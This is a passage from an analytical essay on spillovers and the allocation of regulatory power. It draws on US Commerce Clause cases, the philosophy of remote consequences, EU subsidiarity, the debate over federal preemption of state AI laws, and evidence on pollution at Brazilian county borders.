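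In dissent, Stephen Breyer rejected the new line but suggested that family law and some aspects of education might remain outside federal power. Rehnquist replied that nothing in Breyer's reasoning would keep them there. John Paul Stevens, also dissenting from the new line, pointed out that people buy and sell guns, and that schoolchildren were a substantial market for handguns. This is a good objection, because if growing wheat for one's own bread is economic, carrying a gun that somebody bought is not obviously less so.

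Rehnquist also objected that the government's case would make the Court "pile inference upon inference". This suggests a limit on remote effects, and the objection has some force because uncertainty accumulates along a chain. A chain of four links holds about 6 per cent of the time if each link has an even chance of holding, but about 81 per cent of the time if each link is 95 per cent certain. So a long chain can be reliable, and the majority did not try to estimate how reliable this one was.

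### Six cannabis plants

Diane Monson grew six cannabis plants at her home in California to treat her pain and muscle spasms. Justia's *Gonzales v. Raich* recounts that county officials came to her house in 2002 and concluded that she had broken no state law. Federal agents then seized and destroyed the plants after a three-hour standoff. Monson sued together with Angel Raich, whose doctor believed that going without cannabis could kill her.

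An appeal court had ruled for them by defining a narrow class of people who grow and use cannabis at home, without selling it, on a doctor's advice and in accordance with state law. In 2005 the Supreme Court refused to separate this class from the national drug market. Stevens, now writing for the majority, found the similarities to Filburn's wheat "striking". Home-grown cannabis could enter the illegal market, just as home-grown wheat could enter the legal wheat market, and officials could not easily tell where a particular plant came from.

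The majority also made the threshold easier to meet. It had to find only that Congress had a "rational basis" for thinking home growing substantially affected the national market, not that it actually did. It also adopted a dictionary definition of economics as the production, distribution and consumption of commodities.

Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting, pointed out that this definition covers looking after a relative at home, which replaces paid care, growing vegetables, which replaces a trip to the supermarket, and playing charades, which replaces cinema tickets. She also thought the decision had reduced Lopez to a drafting guide, because the ban on guns near schools would have survived if Congress had made it part of a nationwide ban on possessing or transferring guns. In her view, the Court was rewarding Congress for regulating more than it needed to.

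O'Connor wanted a method that let Congress regulate "more than nothing" and "less than everything". She proposed looking for distinctions that legislators already recognised, such as the one between medical and recreational drugs, and letting a state try its own policy where it had drawn one. People now make the same argument for state AI laws. The majority replied to O'Connor that if home growing for medical use was beyond federal power, home growing for pleasure must be too, whatever state law said about it, which would exempt a large part of the market.

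One sensible idea in the majority's position is to ask whether exempting a group would defeat the rule's purpose. Exempting six plants in one house would not defeat it, though exempting all home growing may well do so. The answer therefore depends on how the exempted group is defined, which was also the problem with the original test.

### Doing nothing

In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court considered a requirement that most Americans have health insurance. The same law made insurers cover people whose treatment cost more than their premiums, and the requirement brought in healthy customers to help pay for them. The government argued that people who failed to buy insurance affected interstate commerce. Chief Justice John Roberts did not think this was enough. He wrote that the Constitution gave Congress the power "to regulate commerce, not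 to compel it".

Roberts was again worried about where the reasoning would lead. *Key Excerpts from U.S. Supreme Court Opinions on Affordable Care Act* (2012) includes his remark that nearly everyone will at some time buy food, clothing, transport and energy. He reasoned that if Congress could order people to buy insurance because of the effects of not buying it, it could also order them to buy particular products in all those markets. According to Sikkenga, a majority of the Court thought the requirement exceeded the commerce power. The Court nevertheless upheld it as a tax, so people who went without insurance still had to pay.

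A rule that counted only what people do would exclude many of the people Goodin wanted to enfranchise, such as patients who would have benefited from a clinic that nobody built. The rule is also sometimes hard to apply. Filburn acted by growing wheat, but one of the effects Jackson relied on was that farmers like him did not buy wheat from anyone else.

The limits that the justices tried had very different fates, and each would put some large effects beyond the reach of Congress.

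| Proposed limit | What the Court did with it | Large effects it would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| The effect must be direct | Abandoned it from 1937 | A near-monopoly of sugar refining |
| The single act must matter by itself | Rejected it in 1942 | All the country's home-grown wheat |
| The activity must be economic | Enforced it in 1995 and 2000, then defined "economic" broadly in 2005 | The costs of violent crime |
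| The person must be doing something | Relied on it in 2012, but upheld the requirement as a tax | The effect on insurers when healthy people stay away |

The two limits that survived, at least in part, depend on the kind of conduct and not the size of its effects. The 2000 decision is the clearest example. Congress had found that violence against women harmed interstate commerce, but the Court still struck down a law that let victims sue in federal court, because the violence was not economic activity.

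So these limits sort large effects from small ones poorly, but the justices had another purpose. Rehnquist defended the division of power between Congress and the states as a protection against tyranny. A limit that Congress cannot get past by producing a better estimate of an effect can help with that. But these limits also leave some real harms that cross state borders to states that may each have little reason to prevent them.

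### Who will be born

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, deny that judges can usually assume the effects of one person's errand fade with distance. Suppose a woman drives to the supermarket for milk and slightly delays some other cars. If one of the drivers was going to conceive a child that day, a difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, and everything that child ever does, including having children, is partly a result of the drive. MacAskill and Mogensen accept that a single drive may not change any conception, but think the risk is large enough for their argument.

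They use road accidents to illustrate the consequences. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three in a thousand accidents are fatal. At that rate, a hundred motorists have about one fatal accident between them. Once the drive has changed the identities of a hundred motorists, it has therefore led to roughly one fatal accident that would not otherwise have happened, and has probably prevented roughly one. Over the centuries, both numbers might reach thousands or even millions.

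This is a serious problem for anyone who believes that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and that the reasons against harming people are stronger than the reasons for helping them. Many people believe both. For example, they would not run over one person on a narrow path to save five others from the tide.

MacAskill and Mogensen compare everyday life to rolling a pair of magic dice. A low roll saves a stranger's life, any other roll kills a stranger, and the roller gets a dollar either way. Most people who hold these beliefs would refuse to roll. But driving to the supermarket for milk seems to be much the same gamble, repeated many times.

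Suppose that a death someone causes counts w times as much as a death she prevents. If the drive causes n deaths and prevents n, its moral score is

n − wn = −(w − 1)n.

If w is 2 and n is 1,000, the score is −1,000, which no amount of milk can outweigh. The score is zero only if w is 1, which means that causing a death is no worse than preventing one is good. Strangers will also die in accidents if the woman stays at home, but she will have allowed those deaths rather than caused them. She and everyone else should therefore do as little as possible.

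MacAskill and Mogensen think this is absurd, and argue that one of the moral beliefs behind it must therefore change. Their preferred solution is to devote one's life to improving the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction, because the expected benefits could be large enough to justify acting. They admit that this is extremely demanding, since it would not justify an ordinary trip to buy milk.

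The case provides the strongest support yet for the interdependence argument's premise that nearly every choice affects people elsewhere, since the effects include who is born and who dies. But sending the choice to a world authority would not avoid such effects, because an order to stay at home would also change who met whom, who was born and who later died on the roads.

### Counting what anyone could expect

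One reply is that the woman doesn't cause these deaths in the sense that matters. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism* gives the example of a schoolteacher who did not cause the birth of a former pupil's child, even if the child would not have been born without the teacher. MacAskill and Mogensen answer similar objections with the case of an arms trader who sells weapons to a murderous dictator. The trader is responsible for the deaths although other people do the killing. In another of their cases, someone presses a button on a box of unknown machinery after learning that a member of the audience will die if they do, and the length and obscurity of the causal chain don't excuse them.

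Both answers work, but in each case the person knows that someone will die. The driver has no idea whether she will cause a particular death or prevent it. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that such ignorance matters morally. MacAskill and Mogensen report his view that effects even an ideally conscientious person could not foresee should ordinarily be of no moral concern.

Lenman's limit needs a definition of "foreseeable". Requiring certainty would excuse a drunk driver who probably won't hit anyone. The definition could instead require a probability above some fixed threshold, say one in a million. MacAskill and Mogensen object that a button with slightly less than a one in a million chance of killing one person is very different from a button with the same chance of killing a million people. The first would cause about a millionth of a death on average, and the second about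 one death. A fixed threshold would exclude both, as well as the risk from each of Bostrom's million actors with a one in ten million chance of destroying the world.

It is therefore better to multiply the size of an effect by its probability. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Greaves explains why this removes most of the problem. She first rejects two simpler solutions, that effects die away over time and that the good and bad ones reliably cancel out. Effects continue because each changed birth leads to more changed births. And if an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, their total is typically about 80 away from zero, far more than the value of the act's intended result.

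But nobody can tell in advance which side of zero the total will be on. For every story in which the drive leads to the birth of a dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which staying at home does. Let the two possible futures have values v₁ and v₂, and let q be the chance that driving leads to the first and staying at home to the second. If the chance of the reverse is also q, the expected difference between driving and staying at home is

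q(v₁ − v₂) + q(v₂ − v₁) = 0.

These effects can be enormous and still add nothing to the case for or against driving.

Lenman objected that we cannot turn ignorance into equal probabilities so easily. If all we know is that someone will take a book from a shelf, we might say the chance that it is red is one in two, since it is either red or not. But we might also list twenty colours and say the chance is one in twenty. Greaves agrees that equal probabilities are not always justified, but thinks they are when the two stories match in every detail except which act comes first. She adds that we could not interpret medical trials without some such reasoning.

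The woman's drive has two sorts of remote effect, which differ in expected value. Its carbon dioxide counts because the expected effect is harm, even though the damage is only about 45 cents. Its influence on who is born may affect thousands of lives, but it is as likely to be good as bad, so it doesn't count. A limit based only on size would wrongly ignore the emissions and count the influence on births.

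The same distinction helps when we add up the effects of many acts. A million drives do about $450,000 of climate damage, because each adds to the warming. Their effects on who is born also add up to a larger total, but we have no better idea of whether that total is good or bad. So we have a reason to treat acts as a class when their expected effects point in the same direction. *Clues for Consequentialists* draws a related conclusion, that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences even if we cannot trace those of a single act. Grouping acts by the direction of their expected effects would still let Congress regulate Filburn's wheat, since every extra bushel pushes the price down. It would probably also allow a federal ban on guns near schools, and it sets no threshold of its own.

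### What expected value leaves out

Greaves's reply does not fully answer the paralysis argument. The good and bad possibilities cancel only for someone who gives them equal weight. If causing a death counts twice as much as preventing one, an even chance of each has an expected score of −0.5, so the argument still applies to the driver.

One way to finish the answer is to consider the people the drive might affect. Each is as likely to gain from it as to lose, so none has a reason to object in advance. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with an imaginary ambulance that automatically runs over a pedestrian whenever this would save more patients on board. Everyone in the town might be safer with such an ambulance, but MacAskill and Mogensen think using it would still be wrong. The reply is less convincing for the drive to the supermarket. The ambulance's makers know exactly how it will kill, and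 when it does, a particular pedestrian has every reason to object, but there is no such person in front of the woman's car.

People need some idea of how a decision would affect them before they can vote on it in their own interests. A stranger whom the drive might either save or kill has no more reason to vote for it than against it. She would have a reason if someone could predict which would happen, so a rule that gives a say only to people who can foresee the effects on them excludes fewer people as prediction improves.

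Greaves thinks that a different kind of ignorance is more troubling. A charity that gives out mosquito nets saves children from dying of malaria, which also changes the size of the population. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we cannot assume that they cancel out. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, and she thinks it is common.

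She considers describing it with a range of reasonable probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose giving the nets is better than withholding them by 5 on some reasonable estimates and worse by 3 on others. One rule permits an act unless some alternative is better on every reasonable estimate, so it permits both giving the nets and withholding them. A stricter rule permits an act only if no alternative is better on any reasonable estimate, so it permits neither.

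Most disputes about spillovers are more like the nets than the drive for milk. If a town wants to allow a new port, economists may reasonably disagree about whether other towns along the coast will gain or lose trade. The permissive rule would allow the town to build the port or not, while the strict rule would forbid both. Handing the decision to the national government would not help unless its estimates were better than the town's.

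## Whether a duty to justify central action can hold

Before the European Union legislates on most subjects, the principle of subsidiarity requires it to show that its member states could not achieve the aim well enough on their own. Showing that a decision affects outsiders is not enough, because some effect can nearly always be found. For example, a town's decision about its port will nearly always have some effect on the next town, which anyone who wants the national government to take over the decision can point to. The question under subsidiarity is whether lower levels of government can cope with such effects.

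The rule is in Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union. It covers subjects on which the Union shares power with its members, such as transport, the environment and consumer protection. On these subjects, the Union may act only if two conditions hold:

- The member states cannot sufficiently achieve the objectives of the proposed action, whether at national, regional or local level.
- The Union can achieve them better because of the action's scale or effects.

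The European Parliament's guide *The principle of subsidiarity* calls the first condition necessity and the second added value. Suppose smoke drifts between two countries that already run a joint scheme to limit it. The Union might run the scheme slightly better, but the two countries are coping, so the Union should stay out despite the spillover. Necessity would matter even more if the centre were a superintelligence, which could probably meet the added value condition almost every time.

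### Three yellow cards

National parliaments check these conditions before a law passes. When the European Commission, which drafts most EU laws, publishes a proposal, any chamber of a national parliament has eight weeks to send a "reasoned opinion" explaining why the proposal breaches subsidiarity. Each of the 27 parliaments has two votes, split between its chambers if it has two, and the consequences depend on how many of the 54 votes the objectors hold.

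| Votes behind the objections | What follows |
|---|---|
| 18 (a third), or 14 (a quarter) on police and criminal justice | Yellow card: the Commission must review the proposal, then keep, change or withdraw it and give reasons |
| 28 (a majority), under the ordinary procedure for making laws | Orange card: if the Commission keeps the proposal, the European Parliament or the member governments can reject it for breaching subsidiarity |

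The European Commission's *Subsidiarity control mechanism* lists three yellow cards and no orange cards since the procedure began in 2009. There appears to have been no fourth yellow card as of late 2026.

The first came in 2012, when 12 of 40 chambers objected to a proposal on the right to take collective action, such as strikes, against businesses operating across borders. The Commission withdrew the proposal, saying it was unlikely to win enough political support to pass, but denied that it breached subsidiarity. In 2013, 14 chambers from 11 countries objected to a European Public Prosecutor's Office, and in 2016 the same number objected to new rules for "posted" workers, whom employers send temporarily to another country. The Commission kept both proposals.

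The European Parliament (2025) counted 577 subsidiarity checks and reasoned opinions from national parliaments since 2009. But a single chamber's objection has no formal effect unless enough others object to the same proposal within eight weeks. *National parliaments’ scrutiny of the principle of subsidiarity*, a review of five years of reasoned opinions, found that chambers also raised matters well beyond subsidiarity. A chamber that dislikes a proposal has an incentive to call it a breach of subsidiarity, which gives the Commission a reason to take such complaints less seriously.

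The European Parliament would like to give national parliamentary chambers twelve weeks to review proposals. A conference of national parliamentary committees also recommended lowering the threshold for a yellow card, but the Commission opposed this, according to Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*. Either reform would probably produce more yellow cards, but the body that wrote the proposal would still decide how to respond to them.

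The low number of cards might also mean that the duty works. The Commission has to explain how each proposal satisfies subsidiarity, and since 2018 it has had a standard grid for assessing this. Officials who cannot think of a convincing explanation may drop the idea before anyone outside the Commission hears of it. Nobody counts these dropped ideas, so the record does not show how much the duty restrains the Commission.

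### A court that defers

Governments can also ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul a law after it passes, including on behalf of their national parliaments. According to the European Parliament, one of its 2021 working papers found that the Court had never struck down a measure for breaching subsidiarity. The Court does not appear to have done so since.

In a 2016 tobacco case, the Court of Justice said it only had to check whether legislators were "entitled to consider", on the basis of a detailed statement, that the Union could better achieve the law's aim. This resembles the "rational basis" that the US Supreme Court accepted in the case about home-grown cannabis. In earlier judgments, the Court of Justice had treated subsidiarity as part of legislators' duty to give reasons for a law, which a clear preamble could satisfy. A law can therefore survive largely because its drafters described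 the problem well.

Judges have respectable reasons for this caution. Deciding whether 27 governments could "sufficiently" reduce smuggling, for example, requires a forecast of what they would do and a judgement of how much smuggling is tolerable, and judges have no special skill at either. But if they leave both questions to the legislators, the centre mostly decides for itself whether its own action is justified.

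The first action a national parliament brought under this procedure shows how the burden of justification can shift to the challengers. In August 2024, 60 of the 577 deputies in the French National Assembly used a right under the French constitution to challenge the Union's new asylum and migration rules. The Court of Justice announced in June 2026, in *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-553/24*, that Tamara Ćapeta, who advises the judges, had recommended rejecting the action. According to Courthouse News' *French bid to sink EU migration pact hits troubled waters*, she found that the challengers had failed to show why governments acting separately could better handle a cross-border problem.

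On that account, the challengers had to show that the states would do better alone, whereas Article 5(3) requires the Union to show that the states could not do well enough alone. The difference matters most when the evidence is poor, because the side with the burden of proof then loses.

The 2021 working paper suggested a separate subsidiarity chamber made up of the presidents of national constitutional courts, who would be less beholden to the Union than its own judges are. They might favour their own states, but the present arrangement carries the opposite risk. The chamber would be reasonable to try after a run of cases without an annulment.

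### An aim that only the centre can achieve

Another weakness, which a better court would not fix, is that both conditions refer to "the objectives of the proposed action", and whoever proposes the action chooses those objectives. The legal scholar Gareth Davies objected in 2006 that subsidiarity therefore takes the Union's goals for granted and settles only who should carry them out.

If the Union wants every street market in Europe to close at the same hour, for instance, no town or country can achieve that alone. Both conditions are met, even if the aim is pointless. If the aim is for stallholders to get enough sleep, each town can arrange that itself. The aim is described differently in the two cases, but the facts about markets are the same.

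The dispute over posted workers followed this pattern. The Commission defended its proposal by arguing that posting workers is by definition transnational. That is true, but a government whose companies win contracts abroad because their wages are lower might not want the Union to narrow the wage gap. Such a government objects to the aim itself, so proving that only the Union can achieve that aim does not answer its objection.

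The ECR Group's *Commission must respect limits of EU competences from the outset*, a statement by a party group in the European Parliament, accuses the Commission of having "legislated first and justified subsidiarity later". Requiring the justification earlier would help if officials were inventing reasons for decisions they had already made, but not if they sincerely wanted something that only the EU could provide.

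A partial remedy is to make the centre state its aim as a benefit to people, without mentioning uniformity or the level of government that will provide it. For example, the aim could be that drivers can rely on a lorry's brakes, but not that all countries have the same brake rules. The centre would then have to explain why separate rules would leave drivers less safe. But some people value uniformity for its own sake, for example because they think every European worker should have the same rights. Whether to adopt uniformity as an aim is a political decision that cannot be settled by applying subsidiarity.

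### Problems that states cannot solve separately

The legal scholars Robert Cooter and Neil Siegel proposed a test that relies less on the centre's own aims. In *Collective Action Federalism* (2010), they read the US Constitution's list of congressional powers as sharing one purpose, to let Congress deal with problems that the states cannot solve separately. Before the Constitution, for example, New York charged fees to ships passing through its waters. Each state with a harbour could gain by charging its neighbours' ships, but they would all be poorer if they all did so.

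A numerical example shows how this differs from the spillover test. Suppose two states share a lake, and stopping its pollution costs each state 6. Each state that stops creates a benefit of 4 for itself and 4 for its neighbour. A state that stops alone therefore loses 2, so neither stops, although each would be 2 better off if both did. This is a collective-action problem, and Congress could solve it by requiring both to stop.

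If most of each state's pollution stays near its own shore, so that a state that stops polluting gains 7 and its neighbour gains 1, each state will stop without encouragement, because 7 is more than the 6 it gives up by stopping. Congress does not need to act, even though the spillover still exists.

Even in the first case, two states might sign an agreement instead. Fifty states would find this much harder, since each can hope to benefit without contributing. The test is close to the condition that Begg, Cremer and colleagues set for centralising power in the European Community.

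Cooter and Siegel think the Supreme Court was wrong to rely on whether an activity is economic. Their test can still explain the result in Lopez, since Texas could ban guns from its schools whatever other states did. It can also explain federal wheat quotas, since a state that cut its own harvest would have raised the price for growers everywhere.

The wheat example also shows that the problem of aims remains. Growers faced a collective-action problem only because they wanted a higher price, and bread buyers were better off while the growers failed to solve it. A state is also a group of people, and its government may want something that many of them don't.

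One-way harm is also a problem for this test. An upstream state that poisons a downstream state's water gains nothing by stopping unless somebody pays it, so the two do not share a problem that cooperation would solve for both. Most people would still want Congress to intervene. The reason would have to be that the downstream state has a right to clean water, or that it loses more than the upstream state gains.

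### One state's rules for everyone's AI

Americans are now having this argument about AI. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argued for federal control of frontier models in his *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025) to a congressional subcommittee. Frontier models are the most capable AI systems, and training one takes months and enormous computing power. He argued that a company cannot afford a separate training run for each state, so if one state changes how a model must be trained, everyone in the country gets the changed model, and people in other states live under rules made by legislators they cannot vote for.

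Frazier contrasts this with a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs raised in certain conditions, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2023. Farmers elsewhere could build new pens for the pigs they meant to sell in California without changing the pork itself. "A pig is a pig", Frazier told the subcommittee, but a model trained under one state's rules will differ from one trained under another's. In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, Frazier calls training two versions a billion-dollar undertaking. He would therefore leave regulation of frontier model development to the federal government and let states regulate how people use the models, for instance by policing deceptive practices.

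This is a good argument against a state rule that changes how models are trained, but many state rules don't. Utah's HB 286, a 2026 bill by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the largest of them would have had to publish a safety plan, plus a child protection plan if their chatbots had many users, likely including minors. They would also have had to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue. A company could have met these requirements without training a separate model for Utah.

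In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found that most state laws were narrower still. In 2024, 41 states passed 107 laws on AI. Twenty-two states banned using AI to make child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images, and 17 restricted its use in political advertising or required that it be disclosed. They agree with Frazier that the case for federal rules is strongest for model development, because developers sell much the same product everywhere. But when they wrote, states had not adopted the conflicting rules that companies feared.

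Frazier's point also applies to a great many laws. In *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, he concedes that nearly every law affecting people in one state may have effects in others, and that courts have given little clear guidance on where to draw the line. Courts can at least measure the cost of making a separate version. Pens are cheap enough for a farmer to run two systems, but training runs are too expensive for an AI company to do the same. That difference would shrink if companies could cheaply adjust a finished model for each state.

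### When a state's choice goes wrong

Even where a rule does bind the whole country, it doesn't follow that the state will choose badly. Let B be the rule's total benefit to the country and C its total cost. A state whose residents receive a share s of both will gain

sB − sC = s(B − C),

which is positive exactly when the country as a whole gains. If its residents also want the same things as other Americans, the state will choose what the country would have chosen.

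The trouble starts when the shares differ. The figures below are invented.

| State | Share of benefit | Share of cost | National benefit and cost | The state's own benefit and cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home to many AI companies | 12% | 30% | 200 and 100 | 24 and 30 | Rejects a rule that would help the country |
| Home to none | 3% | 1% | 50 and 100 | 1.5 and 1 | Passes a rule that harms the country |

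Frazier worries about the second kind of mistake, but the first is equally possible. It is a collective-action problem of the kind Cooter and Siegel describe. If an AI system could help someone release a pathogen, a state that makes its developers take more care protects people in every other state but bears much of the cost itself, so states acting alone might regulate too little.

Having many regulators increases the risk of excessive rules. If each of fifty states had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing a badly mistaken rule on training, and any one of them could bind the country, the chance of at least one such rule would be 92 per cent. But a company can refuse to operate in a small state, so probably only a few large states can bind the country.

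Congress can also respond after a state has acted. Fu and Phillips-Robins recall that Vermont required labels on genetically modified food when no other state had such a law in force. Less than a month after Vermont's law took effect, President Obama signed a much weaker federal standard that overrode it. They point out that about half the states were considering similar rules, and that experts broadly agreed the food posed no additional risk. One unusual state law would seldom be enough to justify federal action. On this view, Congress can often wait until a state has caused a problem.

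### What Washington has tried

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws that the order called "onerous". His reason, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), was that a clutter of state rules was too risky in the race with China. The White House said it would spare laws against fraud and laws protecting consumers and children. States still introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and some came from Republicans.

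Fiefia's bill cleared a Utah House committee without dissent. It died in the Senate after the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable".

Within days of the order, Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected that the president has no authority to cancel state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) also reports that EPIC said the same of the Federal Trade Commission in July, after the agency proposed a statement treating laws like Colorado's AI Act as partly overridden. EPIC's objection is about which part of central government may act, so someone could accept it and still think Congress should override (or "preempt") state laws.

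In June 2026, two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft that would have done this for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the draft covered state laws regulating the development of AI models but not their use, which is close to Frazier's division. The draft would have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. It would also have replaced the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with a federal requirement that large developers publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules.

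Some 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, opposed the three-year freeze. They expected the technology industry to "weaponize" it in court against other state laws. Their fear is reasonable because the line between development and use is unclear. A law that forbids chatbots to encourage children to harm themselves appears to regulate use, but a company might argue that it regulates development because the company could comply only by training its model differently.

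Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It was drawn from the earlier draft, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill would stop states from adding their own duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand and displacing only weaker ones. No AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

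Which of these plans makes sense depends on the problem that Congress is trying to solve.

| What Congress does | If states regulate too little | If one state's rule binds everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Bans state rules and adds none of its own | The problem remains | The ban solves it |
| Sets a minimum that states may exceed | The minimum solves it, if strict enough | The problem remains |
| Sets a single rule that replaces state rules | The rule solves it, if strict enough | The rule solves it |

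A federal ban on state laws, with no federal rule to replace them, passes a subsidiarity test only if the aim is to have fewer rules. It does not help if the aim is to protect people from a catastrophe. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that Congress has seldom overridden state laws without replacing them with a federal rule. A federal minimum does not resolve Frazier's complaint, since the strictest large state could still decide how companies train their models. Somebody would also have to judge whether a state law really is stricter than the minimum, which is hard when, for example, one law requires more disclosure about dangerous capabilities and the other requires more secrecy.

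A single rule looks best in the table but prevents states from correcting Congress if the rule is bad or becomes outdated. When Congress took over limits on car emissions in 1967, it compromised by letting only California seek permission to set its own, and manufacturers adapted to two standards. Training a model twice would cost far more than making two kinds of exhaust system, so this compromise would work better for audits and safety reports than for training itself.

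### Fiefia's division

Fiefia proposed a different split at a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The federal government would deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and states would keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. He said of a three-year freeze on state laws that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

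Frazier divides AI regulation by stage, separating development from use, while Fiefia divides it by harm. They agree about many cases, such as a state law against using AI to cheat pensioners. They could disagree about a rule that makes developers train chatbots to be safer for children. Fiefia would leave that rule to the states, while Frazier would give it to the federal government.

The federal half of Fiefia's division is easy to defend under either Article 5(3) or Cooter and Siegel's test. Utah cannot protect its residents from a pathogen made in Nevada, and each state has a reason to leave expensive precautions to others. The same reasoning also applies above the federal level, because somebody could make the pathogen abroad with a foreign model.

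Fiefia's categories match the spillovers less well on the states' side, because they follow what state governments have traditionally done. A school can deal with a pupil who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate, and a state can punish him. No single state can reach a gang overseas that clones voices to rob people in forty states, even though fraud is a crime that states have traditionally policed. A subsidiarity test would leave the pupil to the state and give the gang to federal investigators, and states could still make their own laws against fraud.

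At the same panel, Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, gave an example of how separate state laws can conflict. Some make websites verify their users' ages, while others restrict the personal information that websites need to do so. If a company truly cannot obey both, somebody has to settle the conflict. Butler thinks Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts as they arise. Schruers wants one national standard, because complying with many would be hardest for small companies and might drive some services out of a state. More evidence about how often the laws really conflict could narrow this disagreement. But Butler and Schruers also differ over how much inconvenience to accept for more protection, and a test of what states can manage cannot resolve that difference.

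Fiefia's own bill seems to fall on the federal side of the line he draws, at least where it deals with frontier safety. He says states have stepped in because Congress has not acted, and he plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session. Frazier replies that if a matter belongs to the federal government, states may not act on it just because Congress hasn't, and he accuses state legislators who think otherwise of a "savior complex".

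The European treaties are closer to Fiefia's position on this point. Where the Union and its members share power, the members may legislate until the Union does. That seems the better rule when the danger is a catastrophe, since a patchy safeguard is usually better than none. It is less attractive if a state's stopgap would bind the whole country, or if Congress has deliberately chosen to impose no rule. When Congress has not acted, it may have decided against a rule or been unable to agree on one, and state legislators who want to act have a reason to claim it could not agree.

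## Whether powers granted for spillovers are used on spillovers

Disputes about who should regulate AI mostly concern harms that nobody has measured yet. Pollution is easier to measure, because scientists can test a river on both sides of a border. It is also a natural test of the spillover argument, because cross-border pollution is one of the two reasons American scholars and legislators most often give for federal environmental law. Researchers have found good evidence that local governments push pollution onto their neighbours. But central governments have held power over pollution for decades while doing little about pollution that crosses borders.

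### Borders that moved

A river may be dirty near a border for reasons unrelated to the border. There may be a large town there, or officials may have chosen to test the water there because it was already bad. Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017), in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, avoided this problem by studying borders that moved.

Brazil's counties used to split often, and their number rose from 4,124 to 5,507 between 1988 and 1996, helped by generous federal subsidies, according to *Is there an economic payoff from creating new local governments?* (2026). A split could move the point where a river leaves the county from 6 km to 3 km away from a monitoring station, although neither the station nor the river had moved. Lipscomb and Mobarak could therefore compare each station with itself as the borders changed, using 5,989 measurements from 372 pairs of upstream and downstream stations.

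They expected a mayor who cares only about local residents to tolerate more pollution near the downstream border, where most of the harm flows into the next county. Brazilian counties can do this mainly by deciding where people may build homes without sewers. They measured pollution by the amount of oxygen that microbes use to break down waste in the water, which mostly indicates sewage.

Pollution rose by 1.5 to 3 per cent with each kilometre the river flowed towards the downstream border. Each extra border between two stations added about 3 per cent. Lipscomb and Mobarak calculate that a typical split raises pollution at a nearby station by about 9 per cent, which brings an average station close to the level at which water is unfit for recreation.

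Counties do not split at random, however. A fast-growing district may be more likely to break away, and growth brings sewage with it. Lipscomb and Mobarak checked this in several ways:

- They compared splits with one another, since some moved a border much closer to a station and others barely moved it. Each extra border then added about 5 per cent, though the effect of distance was no longer statistically significant.
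- They pretended that each split had happened earlier than it did, and found no significant increase in pollution at the imaginary borders.
- They looked at pollution from soil erosion, which a mayor cannot easily steer towards a neighbour, and found no clear pattern around borders.

These checks make it unlikely that growth alone explains the results. *Local Environmental Quality and Inter-jurisdictional Spillovers*, by Hatfield and Kosec, found a similar problem with air in the United States. They used natural features to separate the effect of having many local governments from other differences between metropolitan areas. Areas with more governments had dirtier air, which lowered house values by at least 3 per cent.

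Some Brazilian river basins now have committees in which upstream and downstream counties negotiate. Pollution rose by about 2.1 per cent per kilometre towards the border where no committee was operating, but by only about 0.3 per cent where one was, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Only 339 of the measurements came from places with a committee, so this is weak evidence that committees work. Lipscomb and Mobarak also write that the pattern disappears when neighbouring mayors belong to the same party, but the estimates in their table are nearly the same whether or not the mayors share a party.

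In 1996, Brazil's Congress effectively stopped counties from splitting by centralising approval and requiring evidence that a new county could fund itself. This prevented new borders but did nothing about pollution at the existing ones. A river committee deals with the pollution and leaves the counties to run everything else.

### A neighbour takes over the permits

Under the US Clean Water Act of 1972, factories and sewage works need permits to discharge waste into rivers. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can issue these permits itself or let a state do it. States took over permitting at different times, and seven had not done so by 1995. *Transboundary spillovers and decentralization of environmental policies* (Sigman 2005) used these differences to test whether states were careless with water that was about to flow across their borders.

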